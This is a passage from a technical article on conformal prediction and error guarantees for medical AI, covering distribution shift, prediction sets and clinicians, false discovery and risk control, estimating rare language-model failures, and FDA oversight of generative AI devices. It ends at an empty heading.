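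Eniolade attributes the 80% figure to one model's inaccurate probabilities, but inaccurate probabilities don't invalidate a conformal guarantee. With samples this small, 80% is less than two standard deviations below the target, so it could be chance. The drop in Boston is far too large to be chance, but the comparison was extreme. The Boston records come from a public demonstration dataset intended for software development. Seven of the models' 24 inputs were missing, so Eniolade filled in typical values from the Indian training data. Kidney disease affected 62.5% of the Indian patients and 23.7% of those in Boston. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test rather than an external validation.

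The published counts suggest that the different disease rate was not the main cause. One model, a random forest, missed only two of the 61 Indian patients. Even if both were healthy, a change in the disease rate alone would have left its coverage at about 93%, but it fell to 21%. Another model, a logistic regression, gave each of the 97 Boston patients a single label and covered 23 of them, exactly the number who had the disease. This would happen if it labelled everyone as diseased. The filled-in values may have contributed, since they came from a dataset in which most patients were ill.

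The problem was hard to detect from set size. Four of the five models gave a single label to at least 80% of the Boston patients, and a set that small should mean that the model is confident for good reason. But the fifth returned an empty set for about half of the patients, which would have alerted a doctor.

Other tests on unfamiliar data have had mixed results. Olsson and colleagues tested their system on 179 biopsies with rare tissue patterns. It flagged 80% of them and made three errors, while the network alone made 44. When Hagos and colleagues gave their cervical models images of bone marrow, the sets grew for only one of the three networks. A hospital therefore can't rely on larger sets to reveal that the data have changed.

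### Skin lesions in different groups of patients

The skin-lesion study *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* used two public datasets, one with mostly white patients and the other with Asian patients. It calibrated prediction sets separately on each, and overall coverage matched the 80% target in both.

It compares groups using a different measure, which is how often the correct diagnosis is among the two most probable labels in the set. In the mostly white dataset, this happened in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of lesion, for men and women and across three age ranges. In the Asian dataset, the range was roughly 70% to 90%. Most sets contained one or two labels in the mostly white dataset and several in the Asian dataset.

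These results are weak evidence about ethnicity, because the datasets differ in other ways. The first has eight diagnoses and the second has 12, so the second task is harder regardless of ethnicity. The Asian dataset also has no information on age or sex. The measure also differs from coverage, since a set of four labels can cover the correct diagnosis even when it ranks third.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

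When only the mix of patients has changed, the hospital may be able to reuse its old calibration set. Suppose 20% of the calibration patients are over 70, and ordinary 90% sets miss the correct diagnosis for 30% of them but only 5% of younger patients. At a new hospital where 60% of patients are over 70, the miss rate would be

$$0.6\times 30\% + 0.4\times 5\% = 20\%.$$

*Weighted conformal prediction* corrects this by counting each calibration patient over 70 as three patients and each younger one as half a patient, which reproduces the new hospital's age mix. It then raises the threshold until the weighted miss rate is at most 10%. The weighting reduces precision. By a standard formula, 1,000 calibration cases with these weights give about as much precision as 500 unweighted ones.

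With many features, the hospital can't work out the weights by hand. Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, therefore trained a classifier to guess whether a patient came from the old or the new hospital. If it gives patient $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of coming from the new one, the weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}},$$

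where the second factor corrects for the numbers of patients used to train the classifier. This takes records from the new hospital but no diagnoses or outcomes.

The method assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the hospitals' patients differ, but patients with the same recorded features have the same risk at both. The new hospital's features alone can't confirm this. If its doctors treat the same patients more successfully, or define the disease differently, the weights don't correct for the difference. The new hospital's patients must also resemble some of those in the calibration set. When a new patient resembles almost nobody in it, that patient's own weight dominates the calculation and the prediction set has to include every possible answer.

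Tuwani and Beam tested the method on US intensive-care records, moving models between pairs of hospitals. The hospitals differed so much that, given one patient from each, the classifier could tell which patient came from which hospital 94% of the time on average. The table shows how often the sets missed the 90% coverage target and their average size.

| Prediction task | Missed target, unweighted | Missed target, weighted | Average size, unweighted | Average size, weighted |
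|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 63% | 5% | 1.31 of 2 labels | 1.64 of 2 labels |
| Which of eight conditions | 78% | 27% | 4.85 labels | 6.81 labels |
| Remaining stay | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

Random variation should push even a valid method's observed coverage below 90% in about half of all tests. The unweighted sets missed that target in 60% of tests, which is only somewhat more often than expected, but some of their shortfalls were as large as 30 percentage points. The weighted sets missed it in only 5% of tests, which suggests that they often covered more than they needed to. For remaining length of stay, they were too wide to be useful for planning hospital beds.

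For predicted deaths, weighting raised the number of ethnic groups that met the coverage target from one to five of the six, although Tuwani and Beam had not designed the weights for this. For remaining length of stay, coverage in the groups was still too low with weighting.

A simpler correction works when the features of acceptable and unacceptable drafts stay the same and only their proportions change. In the earlier example, the hospital could ask radiologists to check a random sample of new drafts. They would find that about 90% are unacceptable, and the hospital could then run Benjamini-Hochberg at a target of 5%/1.8, or about 2.8%. For prediction sets, setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis protects against the same kind of change, because coverage within a diagnosis doesn't depend on how common it is.

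### Recalibration, online adjustment and monitoring

The hospital can recalibrate on newly labelled cases without knowing what changed. This assumes only that future cases will resemble the new calibration cases. However, the hospital has to collect enough new cases, and it has no valid guarantee while it does so. With a small calibration set, the threshold is also more likely to let through too many false discoveries by chance.

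Model updates are the easiest change to deal with. The hospital can run the new model on its old X-rays, compare the drafts with the radiologists' reports and recompute the threshold. This doesn't work if the new model was trained on those X-rays.

Hullman and colleagues describe a group of *online* methods that adjust the threshold after seeing whether recent sets contained the correct answer. In the basic version, the error level $\alpha_t$ for case $t$ changes by the rule

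$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. With a 10% target and $\gamma=0.05$, a miss lowers the error level by 4.5 percentage points, so the next set is larger. A success raises it by half a point.

The guarantee needs no exchangeability at all. If the method returns every answer when $\alpha_t$ falls to zero and an empty set when it reaches one, $\alpha_t$ can never move far outside that range. Adding up the changes over $T$ cases then shows that the average miss rate must be close to the target:

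$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With these values and a starting level of 10%, the miss rate over 1,000 cases is within 1.9 percentage points of the target, even if the patients change every day.

But this is an average over time, and a method could achieve it by returning every possible diagnosis to 90% of patients and nothing to the rest. Larger sets for later patients also don't help earlier patients whose sets missed their diagnosis. The hospital also has to learn the correct answer for each case soon after the decision, which is realistic for predicting tomorrow's bed occupancy but not for X-ray reports that nobody reads again.

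Monitoring a random sample of released drafts requires far fewer labels. If a radiologist checks 20 drafts and the hospital raises an alarm at four or more errors, a system with a true error share of 5% triggers a false alarm 1.6% of the time. If the share has risen to 33%, the alarm goes off 94% of the time. Smaller increases take more drafts to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 9%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the radiologist must check about 225. The sample has to come from released drafts because the errors in held-back drafts are little guide to the errors in the drafts patients receive.

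A hospital can also compare the model's predictions on new and old cases, as Olsson and colleagues did with a standard statistical test. They needed 49 slides to detect the new scanner and 10 to 12 to detect slides from another hospital. Such a difference is a reason to investigate, but the hospital needs labels to measure how much the error rate has changed.

### What people do with prediction sets

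A prediction set with the right coverage may still not improve decisions. In controlled experiments, prediction sets have made people more accurate, though often by only a few percentage points. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 paid members of the public to one of three tasks: recognizing an object in a photo shown for a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. A third of them worked without help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set with about the same coverage.

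People with conformal sets were more accurate than the other two groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for those who always saw three answers. The conformal sets were smaller on average, and their size also indicated how certain the model was. When the experimenters repeated the task with larger sets, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

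Participants also relied on the sets about as much as the stated coverage warranted. They chose an answer from the set 92% to 99% of the time, within about a percentage point of the coverage they had been told. However, they learned the correct answer after every question, which doctors rarely do. On two of the three tasks, the model's first choice was also more accurate than the people it was helping. On the emotion task, participants would have done better to always accept that choice, which was right 67.2% of the time.

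Hullman and colleagues consider the benefits in this research small. In an image-labelling study they cite, prediction sets had their greatest advantage on images unlike the training data, where participants were only four percentage points more accurate than with a list of the model's top answers and their probabilities. Hullman and colleagues suggest that sets are hard to use partly because they don't show which member is most likely, so there is no single best way to use them. Some participants in that study chose an answer first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow the options before looking closely at the image.

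Hullman and colleagues describe a theorem that gives a cautious doctor a clearer rule: someone who knows only the set and wants to limit bad outcomes should choose the action whose worst result across the listed diagnoses is least harmful. If the set contains psoriasis and melanoma, the doctor should follow up as if the patient had melanoma. In interviews, clinicians similarly described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous.

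Prediction sets may also improve people's accuracy more on some groups of cases than on others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap, called *disparate impact*, in randomized experiments. If sets add ten percentage points for one group and four for another, the disparate impact is six points. Ordinary conformal sets produced a gap, and calibrating each group separately to equalize coverage widened it.

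They attribute this to set size. Ordinary sets tend to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups more often than necessary. Equalizing coverage means adding labels to the hard group's sets and removing them from the easy group's. People do better with short sets, so the group that was already easier gains more. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend making set size, rather than coverage, about equal across groups.

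That advice suits people who must pick one answer from the set, as the participants did, but it is less suitable for a doctor who uses the set to decide which dangerous diagnoses to rule out. Shorter sets for a hard-to-diagnose group are easier to read, but they leave out the correct diagnosis more often.

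## Does a bounded error rate limit rare and severe errors?

Even where a false discovery rate (FDR) guarantee holds on real patients, all errors count equally, so a missed collapsed lung counts the same as an overlooked rib fracture. The guarantee also limits only the share of released outputs that are wrong, so the number of errors it permits grows as more outputs are released. A procedure that releases a million outputs at a 5% rate may release 50,000 wrong ones.

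Much lower error rates can also produce many failures when a model is heavily used. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure in one answer in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day.

### Twenty reports for one patient

A patient with a chronic lung disease might receive 20 certified reports over several years. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

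$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

The FDR guarantee doesn't ensure that errors are independent or that each patient's error rate is 5%. Suppose the model misreads all 20 of a patient's X-rays if the patient has some unusual anatomy, and none otherwise. The chance of at least one error could then be only 5%, but a patient with any errors would have 20. If instead every patient gets exactly one wrong report, the chance of at least one error is 100%. The expected number of errors per patient is one in both cases, as it is when errors are independent with a 5% rate. In the earlier example, 32% of the minority group's certified reports were wrong, so the expected number for a patient in that group is 6.4.

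### Limiting the number of errors

The familywise error rate, $\mathbb{P}(V\ge 1)$, is the probability of releasing any wrong draft, where $V$ is the number of wrong drafts released. The simplest way to keep it at 5% for 500 drafts is to divide the 5% among them, which gives the p-value cutoff of one in 10,000 mentioned earlier. A conformal p-value that small requires at least 9,999 calibration cases, so a hospital with 1,000 has to hold back every draft.

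A cleverer rule would not help much. Under the strictest cutoff that a calibration set can supply, the hospital releases only the new drafts that rank above every bad calibration draft. If we pool the 1,000 calibration drafts with the 500 new ones, the highest-ranked bad draft is equally likely to be any of the 1,500. The probability that it is new, and that the hospital therefore releases it, is one in three. Lowering this probability to 5% would take 9,500 calibration drafts, or 19 for every new one.

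Dividing the 5% also works for one patient's 20 reports. Each report may then have at most a 0.25% chance of being wrong, and the 5% limit holds whether or not the errors are independent. Song and colleagues mention a compromise, the *k-familywise error rate*, as a forerunner of their own bounds. It is $\mathbb{P}(V\ge k)$, the probability of at least $k$ errors, so a hospital that could cope with four errors but not five would set $k=5$.

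Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, offer a cheaper limit, on the expected number of errors. For errors that either happen or don't, their rule releases every draft with a p-value of at most $\alpha$, without the Benjamini-Hochberg step, and

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le\alpha m .$$

With $\alpha=1\%$ and 500 drafts, at most five released drafts are wrong on average. In the earlier example, 300 drafts passed at an FDR of 5%, and 240 of them had p-values of 0.01 or less. The new limit would hold back the other 60, of which about ten were wrong and 50 were fine. Bai and Jin point out that such a rule may still release a few comparatively risky cases. For example, if only ten drafts pass and five of them are wrong, the hospital is still within its limit.

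### Making severe errors count for more

None of these limits distinguishes a collapsed lung from a rib fracture. An older remedy is the *weighted FDR*, which gives each draft a weight $w_j$ and bounds

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{total weight of the wrong released drafts}}{\text{total weight of all released drafts}}\right],$$

with the ratio set to zero if the hospital releases nothing. Suppose 250 released drafts are routine, with weight 1, and 50 come from the emergency department, with weight 10. If five routine drafts and ten emergency drafts are wrong, the false discovery proportion (FDP) is 5% but the weighted share is 105/750, or 14%. Meeting a 5% limit would mean holding back more emergency drafts. The weights have to be set before anyone knows the truth, however, and the harm from an error depends on what the draft missed. A routine X-ray can show a collapsed lung too.

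Bai and Jin's method, SCoRE, lets the harm depend on the unknown truth. Each draft has a loss $L_j$ between 0 and 1, which the hospital can compute for past cases but not for new ones. The *selective deployment risk* is the expected average loss per released draft:

$$\mathrm{SDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{released}}L_j}{\max(R,1)}\right]\le\alpha,$$

where $R$ is the number of released drafts. If every loss is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary FDR. The method gives each draft an e-value $E_j$, built from the calibration losses so that $\mathbb{E}[L_jE_j]\le 1$, and releases a draft only if $E_j\ge m/(\alpha R)$. A released draft therefore adds $L_j/R\le\alpha L_jE_j/m$ to the average loss, and the $m$ drafts together add at most $\alpha$ in expectation.

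Suppose a missed collapsed lung has a loss of 1 and a minor slip a loss of 0.05. Three batches of 300 released reports with 15 errors each then look very different:

| Errors among 300 reports | FDP | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minor slips | 5% | 0.25% |
| 14 minor slips, 1 missed collapsed lung | 5% | 0.57% |
| 15 missed collapsed lungs | 5% | 5% |

A 5% target would be useless here, since it permits all three. A 0.5% target allows a total loss of 1.5 across the hospital's 300 reports, which could be 30 minor slips, or one missed collapsed lung and ten minor slips. A limit on average loss always allows such trade-offs, and someone has to decide that 20 slips are as bad as one missed collapsed lung.

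Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on AI-written chest X-ray reports, with a loss that weighted missed findings and false findings differently. With only 100 calibration cases, the average loss over 100 runs stayed close to its target. In simulations, thresholds based on general bounds for how far a sample average can differ from the true average also kept the loss within its limit, but they released far fewer cases than SCoRE did.

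### More cautious outputs instead of fewer

Sometimes a system can make an output more cautious instead of withholding it. For this situation, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split conformal prediction from a yes-or-no miss to any bounded loss that never rises as the output becomes more cautious. If $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration case $i$ at caution level $\lambda$ and $B$ is the largest possible loss, their method uses the lowest $\lambda$ for which

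$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

This treats the new case as if it had the worst possible loss. The new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ cases, so its expected loss is at most $\alpha$.

In one experiment, a model outlined polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the fraction of the polyp's pixels that the outline missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.9%. A stricter limit requires a larger outline, which takes in more healthy tissue. An average loss of 10% could mean that the model misses the edge of every polyp, or that it outlines nine polyps completely and overlooks the tenth.

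The method needs more calibration cases when the maximum loss $B$ is larger, because it requires $n\ge B/\alpha-1$. Suppose a minor slip has a loss of 1 and the limit is an average loss of 0.05 per case. The method then needs at least 19 calibration cases if no error is worse than a minor slip, and at least 1,999 if a severe error counts as 100 slips.

The guarantee covers all cases, and a limit on released cases alone is harder to obtain. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) attributes this to the denominator, which is the number of released cases and changes with the threshold. A stricter threshold removes good outputs as well as bad ones, so the average loss of the rest can rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if losses can rise with caution, the expected loss may come arbitrarily close to $B$. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic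 Losses* (2026) allows such rises but requires *stability*, which roughly means that no single case changes the chosen setting much. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) select the cases first, then calibrate only on past cases that pass the same selection. For a limit of 0.1%, at least 999 past cases must pass.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the condition altogether by testing each candidate threshold on the calibration data, as some of the methods described earlier do. They limit the familywise error rate over thresholds, not over outputs, at $\delta$. Any threshold $\hat\lambda$ chosen from those that pass satisfies

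$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{risk at }\hat\lambda\le\alpha\big)\ge 1-\delta ,$$

where the probability is over calibration sets. The risk can be the error rate among released outputs, and there can be several risks with separate limits. A hospital could therefore allow errors of any kind in 5% of released reports but missed collapsed lungs in only 0.1%, which rules out exchanging one for the other. In an experiment with two limits on small photographs, the procedure broke a limit in 10% of runs, exactly the permitted $\delta$.

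As with COIN, this confidence requires a safety margin, which becomes the main obstacle when the limit is very low. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that guarantees on an expected value are typically tighter.

### Why rare errors need so many cases

Suppose a radiologist checks $n$ released reports and finds no missed collapsed lung. If the true rate of such errors is $p$ and the reports are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

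$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 reports without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Reviewing 30,000 reports at five minutes each would take a radiologist 2,500 hours. If one failure is found, the number of reports needed rises to about 47,000.

A safe system can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 reports. Even if its rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 26%.

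The bound also depends on whether we count all patients or only those with the condition. If one X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, the 30,000 reports include about 300 such patients. Finding no misses among them puts the miss rate for people with a collapsed lung below about 1%, while the bound of one in 10,000 applies to all reports. The 30,000 must also be reports that the procedure would release. If it releases 60% of drafts, getting that many requires labelling 50,000 drafts.

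The same scarcity limits conformal methods. At an FDR target of 0.1% for missed collapsed lungs alone, a hospital with 1,000 calibration cases and 500 new drafts must release either all 500 drafts or none.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have recently tried to estimate the probability of a language model's failures before they occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define the task as estimating how often a model's output has some property that software can check, for inputs drawn from a known distribution. When the probability is far below $1/n$, a sample of $n$ outputs almost always contains no failures, so sampling usually can't distinguish a probability of one in $10^{10}$ from one in $10^{20}$.

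*Importance sampling* makes the failure common and then corrects for having done so. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, keep the prompt fixed and retrain a copy of the model to fail often. If the original model produces an answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and the copy with probability $q(y)$, they draw $N$ answers from the copy and compute

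$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j:\ y_j\ \text{is a failure}}\frac{p(y_j)}{q(y_j)} .$$

A failing answer that the copy gives a million times as often as the original counts as a millionth of a failure.

Estimating a probability of one in a billion to within about 10% would take roughly 100 billion ordinary runs. For events rarer than one in ten million, Yang and colleagues' method needed on average less than 1/800 as much computation as ordinary sampling. Its estimates are still rough, and 95% of those made with 128 samples from a retrained copy of GPT-2 were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. The tests used small models and harmless events, such as the appearance of one particular word, because the true probabilities of these events can be computed another way.

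The method relies on the copy finding every important way the model can fail. If the model can fail in two ways and the copy learns only one, the estimate leaves out the other. Yang and colleagues warn that their measure of sampling quality can still look good when this happens. Training the copy also requires a signal that shows when an answer is getting closer to failure.

Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy unfinished answers that seem to be heading for failure and drop some of the others. Each answer carries a weight that corrects for the copying, so the estimated failure probability is right on average even if they choose badly, though bad choices make it less precise. In their main experiment, on toxic text from a small story-writing model, the best version was about as precise as ordinary sampling with twice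 as many samples, and the worst was only as precise as ordinary sampling with less than a fifth as many. The true probability was about one in 80,000, and even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation larger than that.

Another approach divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If each of nine stages has a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened, the whole series has a one-in-a-billion chance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this to a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally before choosing a word. The method fits a probability distribution to ordinary activations and simulates from its extremes, so the estimate depends on whether the fitted distribution is accurate at those extremes, where there is almost no data. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026)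 borrows similar techniques from statistical physics.

Parulekar and Liu also consider whether an estimator should err high or low. Some methods return exactly zero when their search finds no failure, which an auditor could misread as proof of safety. An older method they tested tended to overestimate, and they suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic failures may prefer such a method, while users who would suffer from false alarms may not.

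These methods reduce the number of model runs needed, but not the number of diagnoses needed to check the outputs. They require software that can recognize a failure from the text alone, such as a forbidden word or an impossible dose. The text of a report can't show that it missed a collapsed lung, and a hospital with software that could reliably detect one in the patient would use that software to write the reports. The $3/n$ rule still applies to errors of this kind.

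### Average losses and worst cases

All the guarantees so far average over inputs. Let $\ell(x)$ be the expected loss for input $x$. An average bound and a worst-case bound are then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(X)]\le\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell(x)\le c\ \text{ for every possible } x .$$

If a chatbot always gives dangerous advice in response to one prompt in a million and never otherwise, its average failure rate is one in a million, but someone who knows the prompt can make the chatbot fail every time.

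An average bound is appropriate when inputs don't depend on the system's weaknesses and harm adds up over cases. For example, patients don't choose their anatomy to confuse a model, and a hospital comparing two drafting systems should want the one that causes less total harm. A worst-case bound is appropriate when someone may search for an input that makes the system fail, or when a single failure would be intolerable, however rare. A deliberate attack that finds such an input shows that a worst-case bound does not hold, but as Yang and colleagues point out, it does not show how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.

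As with guarantees for each individual, past cases alone cannot establish a useful worst-case bound, because the dangerous input may not be among them. Such a bound has to come from a proof about the system or a restriction on what it can do. For example, a pharmacy program that blocks every dose above a fixed maximum prevents that error for all inputs, regardless of which model proposed the dose. No equally simple rule can block every report that misses a collapsed lung.

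### When errors are cheap to catch

Benjamini and Hochberg originally defended the FDR by arguing that later testing removes the errors, and this defence still holds for drug screening. Song and colleagues apply similar reasoning to searching data for fraud. The relevant measure in both cases is the share of follow-up investigations that are worthwhile.

Suppose the 300 certified items are drug candidates instead of reports, with 285 active and 15 inactive. Limiting the expected number of errors to five would spare the laboratory about ten tests of inactive candidates but lose 50 active ones. With 1,000 calibration cases, limiting the familywise error rate to 5% would lose all 285 active candidates.

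Zhu and Simeone let users state such preferences as a *utility*, a formula that rewards a longer list and penalizes errors. One utility they suggest is the expected number of correct selections. By that measure, the list of 300 scores 285 and the list of 240 scores 235, so the looser limit is better. For the X-ray reports in the earlier example, the shorter list was better because one error cancelled the benefit of 19 correct reports. A radiologist who read every released report could make errors almost as easy to catch as in the laboratory, but certification would then save little reading time.

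## What do medical regulators ask for, and does an average guarantee supply it?

Medical device regulators routinely accept averages. A company seeking to sell a diagnostic test normally has to report its *sensitivity* and *specificity*, the shares of people with and without the disease whom the test classifies correctly. Both are averages over the patients in a study, and the company isn't expected to prove that the test will be right for a particular patient. A regulator therefore can't reject a false discovery rate (FDR) or coverage guarantee merely because it is an average. But regulators usually ask for a different average, and for several things that an average can't provide.

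### How a diagnostic study works

Suppose a company has software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The company defines the intended population, such as adults in emergency departments, and fixes the software's settings. It then collects 1,000 X-rays not used in development, and radiologists determine whether each shows a collapsed lung. If 200 do and the software flags 184 of them, the sensitivity is 92%. If it also flags 40 of the other 800, the specificity is 95%.

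A different 1,000 X-rays would have given slightly different figures, so the company adds 95% confidence limits, here about 87% to 95% for sensitivity and 93% to 96% for specificity. If the company had committed beforehand to a sensitivity above 85%, the study succeeds, because even the lower limit exceeds that. With only 25 collapsed lungs in the study and 23 of them flagged, sensitivity would still be 92%, but the lower limit would be 74% and the study would fail.

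COIN and Learn then Test offer similar assurance. Conformal Alignment and ordinary prediction sets offer less of this assurance than a routine diagnostic study does, because their guarantees average over calibration sets.

Sensitivity also has a different denominator from the FDR. It is a share of the people who have the condition, while the FDR concerns a share of the outputs that the procedure releases, and neither figure determines the other. In the study, 40 of the 224 flags, or 18%, were false alarms. If only one X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung in ordinary use, 84% of the flags would be false alarms at the same sensitivity and specificity. Now suppose a hospital releases 300 draft reports and three of the patients have a collapsed lung. If those three drafts miss it and the other 297 are right, the false discovery proportion is 1%, within a 5% target, but sensitivity among the released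 reports is zero.

A regulator has good reason to care more about sensitivity when a condition is dangerous. Prediction sets calibrated separately for each diagnosis guarantee something close to sensitivity, but sets with only the ordinary marginal guarantee don't.

A diagnostic study also normally tests a device with fixed settings, but Conformal Alignment resets its cutoff for every batch. The company could submit the rule for calculating the cutoff instead of a fixed value, but it would then have to test that rule on realistic batches, including those from days with few patients or an unusual mix of patients.

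### What the US regulator has said so far

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective, and the evidence it expects depends on the device's intended use and risk. Generative AI can make the intended use hard to define. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, warned that a device's limits may be uncertain if its model can take on diverse new tasks. This is also a problem for conformal methods, because nobody can draw a representative calibration set without knowing which questions a chatbot is meant to answer.

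The advisers wanted manufacturers to describe the intended population and setting and to estimate the uncertainty in the data and the model, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) account of the meeting. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommending that manufacturers report performance overall and in relevant subgroups, describe the uncertainty in their results, and explain how they would monitor the device after release. Draft guidance is open to comment and not binding, and even final FDA guidance normally gives recommendations rather than legal requirements.

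The FDA's most detailed treatment of generative AI, a discussion paper issued on 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public, has even less force. The accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not draft or final guidance, proposes no change of policy and sets no expectations for evidence in future applications. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, estimates that formal policy could be months or years away. For AI devices in general, the FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance followed years later. A manufacturer can't cite the 2026 paper as a standard its device meets, but the questions show which problems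 the FDA considers unsolved.

### Risk on two axes

The discussion paper describes a possible way to grade risk along two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone's action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the agency's examples of lower and higher risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department carries a lot, even though the software only provides information. When software acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

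Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive by becoming more specific or personal, and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. For tools that tell people when to seek care, the agency counts both failing to send people who need care and sending people who don't, since sending everyone to hospital also does harm.

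An FDR certificate contains no information about either axis, so a 5% error rate looks the same for poison ivy as for chest pain. A regulator could set a stricter target for riskier uses, but Covington points out that the FDA has not said how closely it would scrutinize each part of the grid.

The hospital's X-ray system also shows that a product can be hard to place on the grid. A draft report only informs the treating doctor, which suggests a low position on the first axis. But the selection procedure automatically determines which drafts no radiologist needs to read, and a patient can be sent home with a collapsed lung that the report wrongly ruled out. If the FDA graded the drafting model and the selection procedure together, the system would probably rank much higher than a drafting tool whose output is always checked by a radiologist.

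### Exams and clinical confirmation

The FDA is considering a way to evaluate devices before they go on sale, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Each device would first undergo standardized tests, which the agency calls *benchmarking*, and then *clinical confirmation* under realistic conditions. The tests would apply to the finished product as users would see it, not just the underlying model.

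Innolitics lists ten elements that such tests might cover. One is performance across demographic groups, dialects and literacy levels. Another is whether the device expresses suitable uncertainty and defers to a clinician, with false confidence counting as a safety failure. Conformal selection could help here, because it is a rule for deferring to a human. But unnecessary refusals can also count as failures, so a manufacturer would have to report power along with the FDR.

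*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's reason for looking beyond ordinary software testing. Such testing relies on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, and generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical.

Conformal methods depend on a representative sample, but for an average guarantee, the size of the range of possible inputs matters much less than the FDA's wording suggests. A random sample of 1,000 questions that patients really ask is enough to calibrate an average guarantee for all such questions, just as an opinion poll of 1,000 people doesn't need to include every kind of voter. The FDA's worry is justified for rare and dangerous inputs, which a sample of 1,000 will probably miss.

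In practice, nobody has a random sample of the questions patients will ask before launch, and public benchmarks are a poor substitute. *MedQA*, which *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes as a prominent benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A threshold calibrated on MedQA comes with a guarantee for more exam questions of the same kind, but not for the questions patients ask.

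Clinical confirmation offers a better source of calibration cases. Methods range from tests on past patients' records to prospective clinical studies, though the FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study. One option is *shadow deployment*, in which the device runs in a live clinic but its outputs don't affect care. The hospital could run its drafting system this way for several months while radiologists wrote every report as usual. This would give it the data conformal selection needs, which is draft reports paired with trusted human reports for its own patients and scanners. These cases still wouldn't perfectly match later ones, since doctors may order different X-rays once they start to rely on the system.

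The number of cases needed is an open question. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers the proposed methods reasonable and familiar from other devices, but expects sample sizes and statistical analysis to be the hard part. The FDA asks for advice on both.

Suppose 3% of released reports are wrong and the manufacturer has to show that the FDR is below 5%. To have an 80% chance of succeeding at the usual level of confidence, it needs radiologists to check about 630 released reports. Showing the same for a group that makes up a tenth of the reports takes about 630 from that group, or about 6,300 in total if the manufacturer samples at random from all released reports.

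### Compared with whom?

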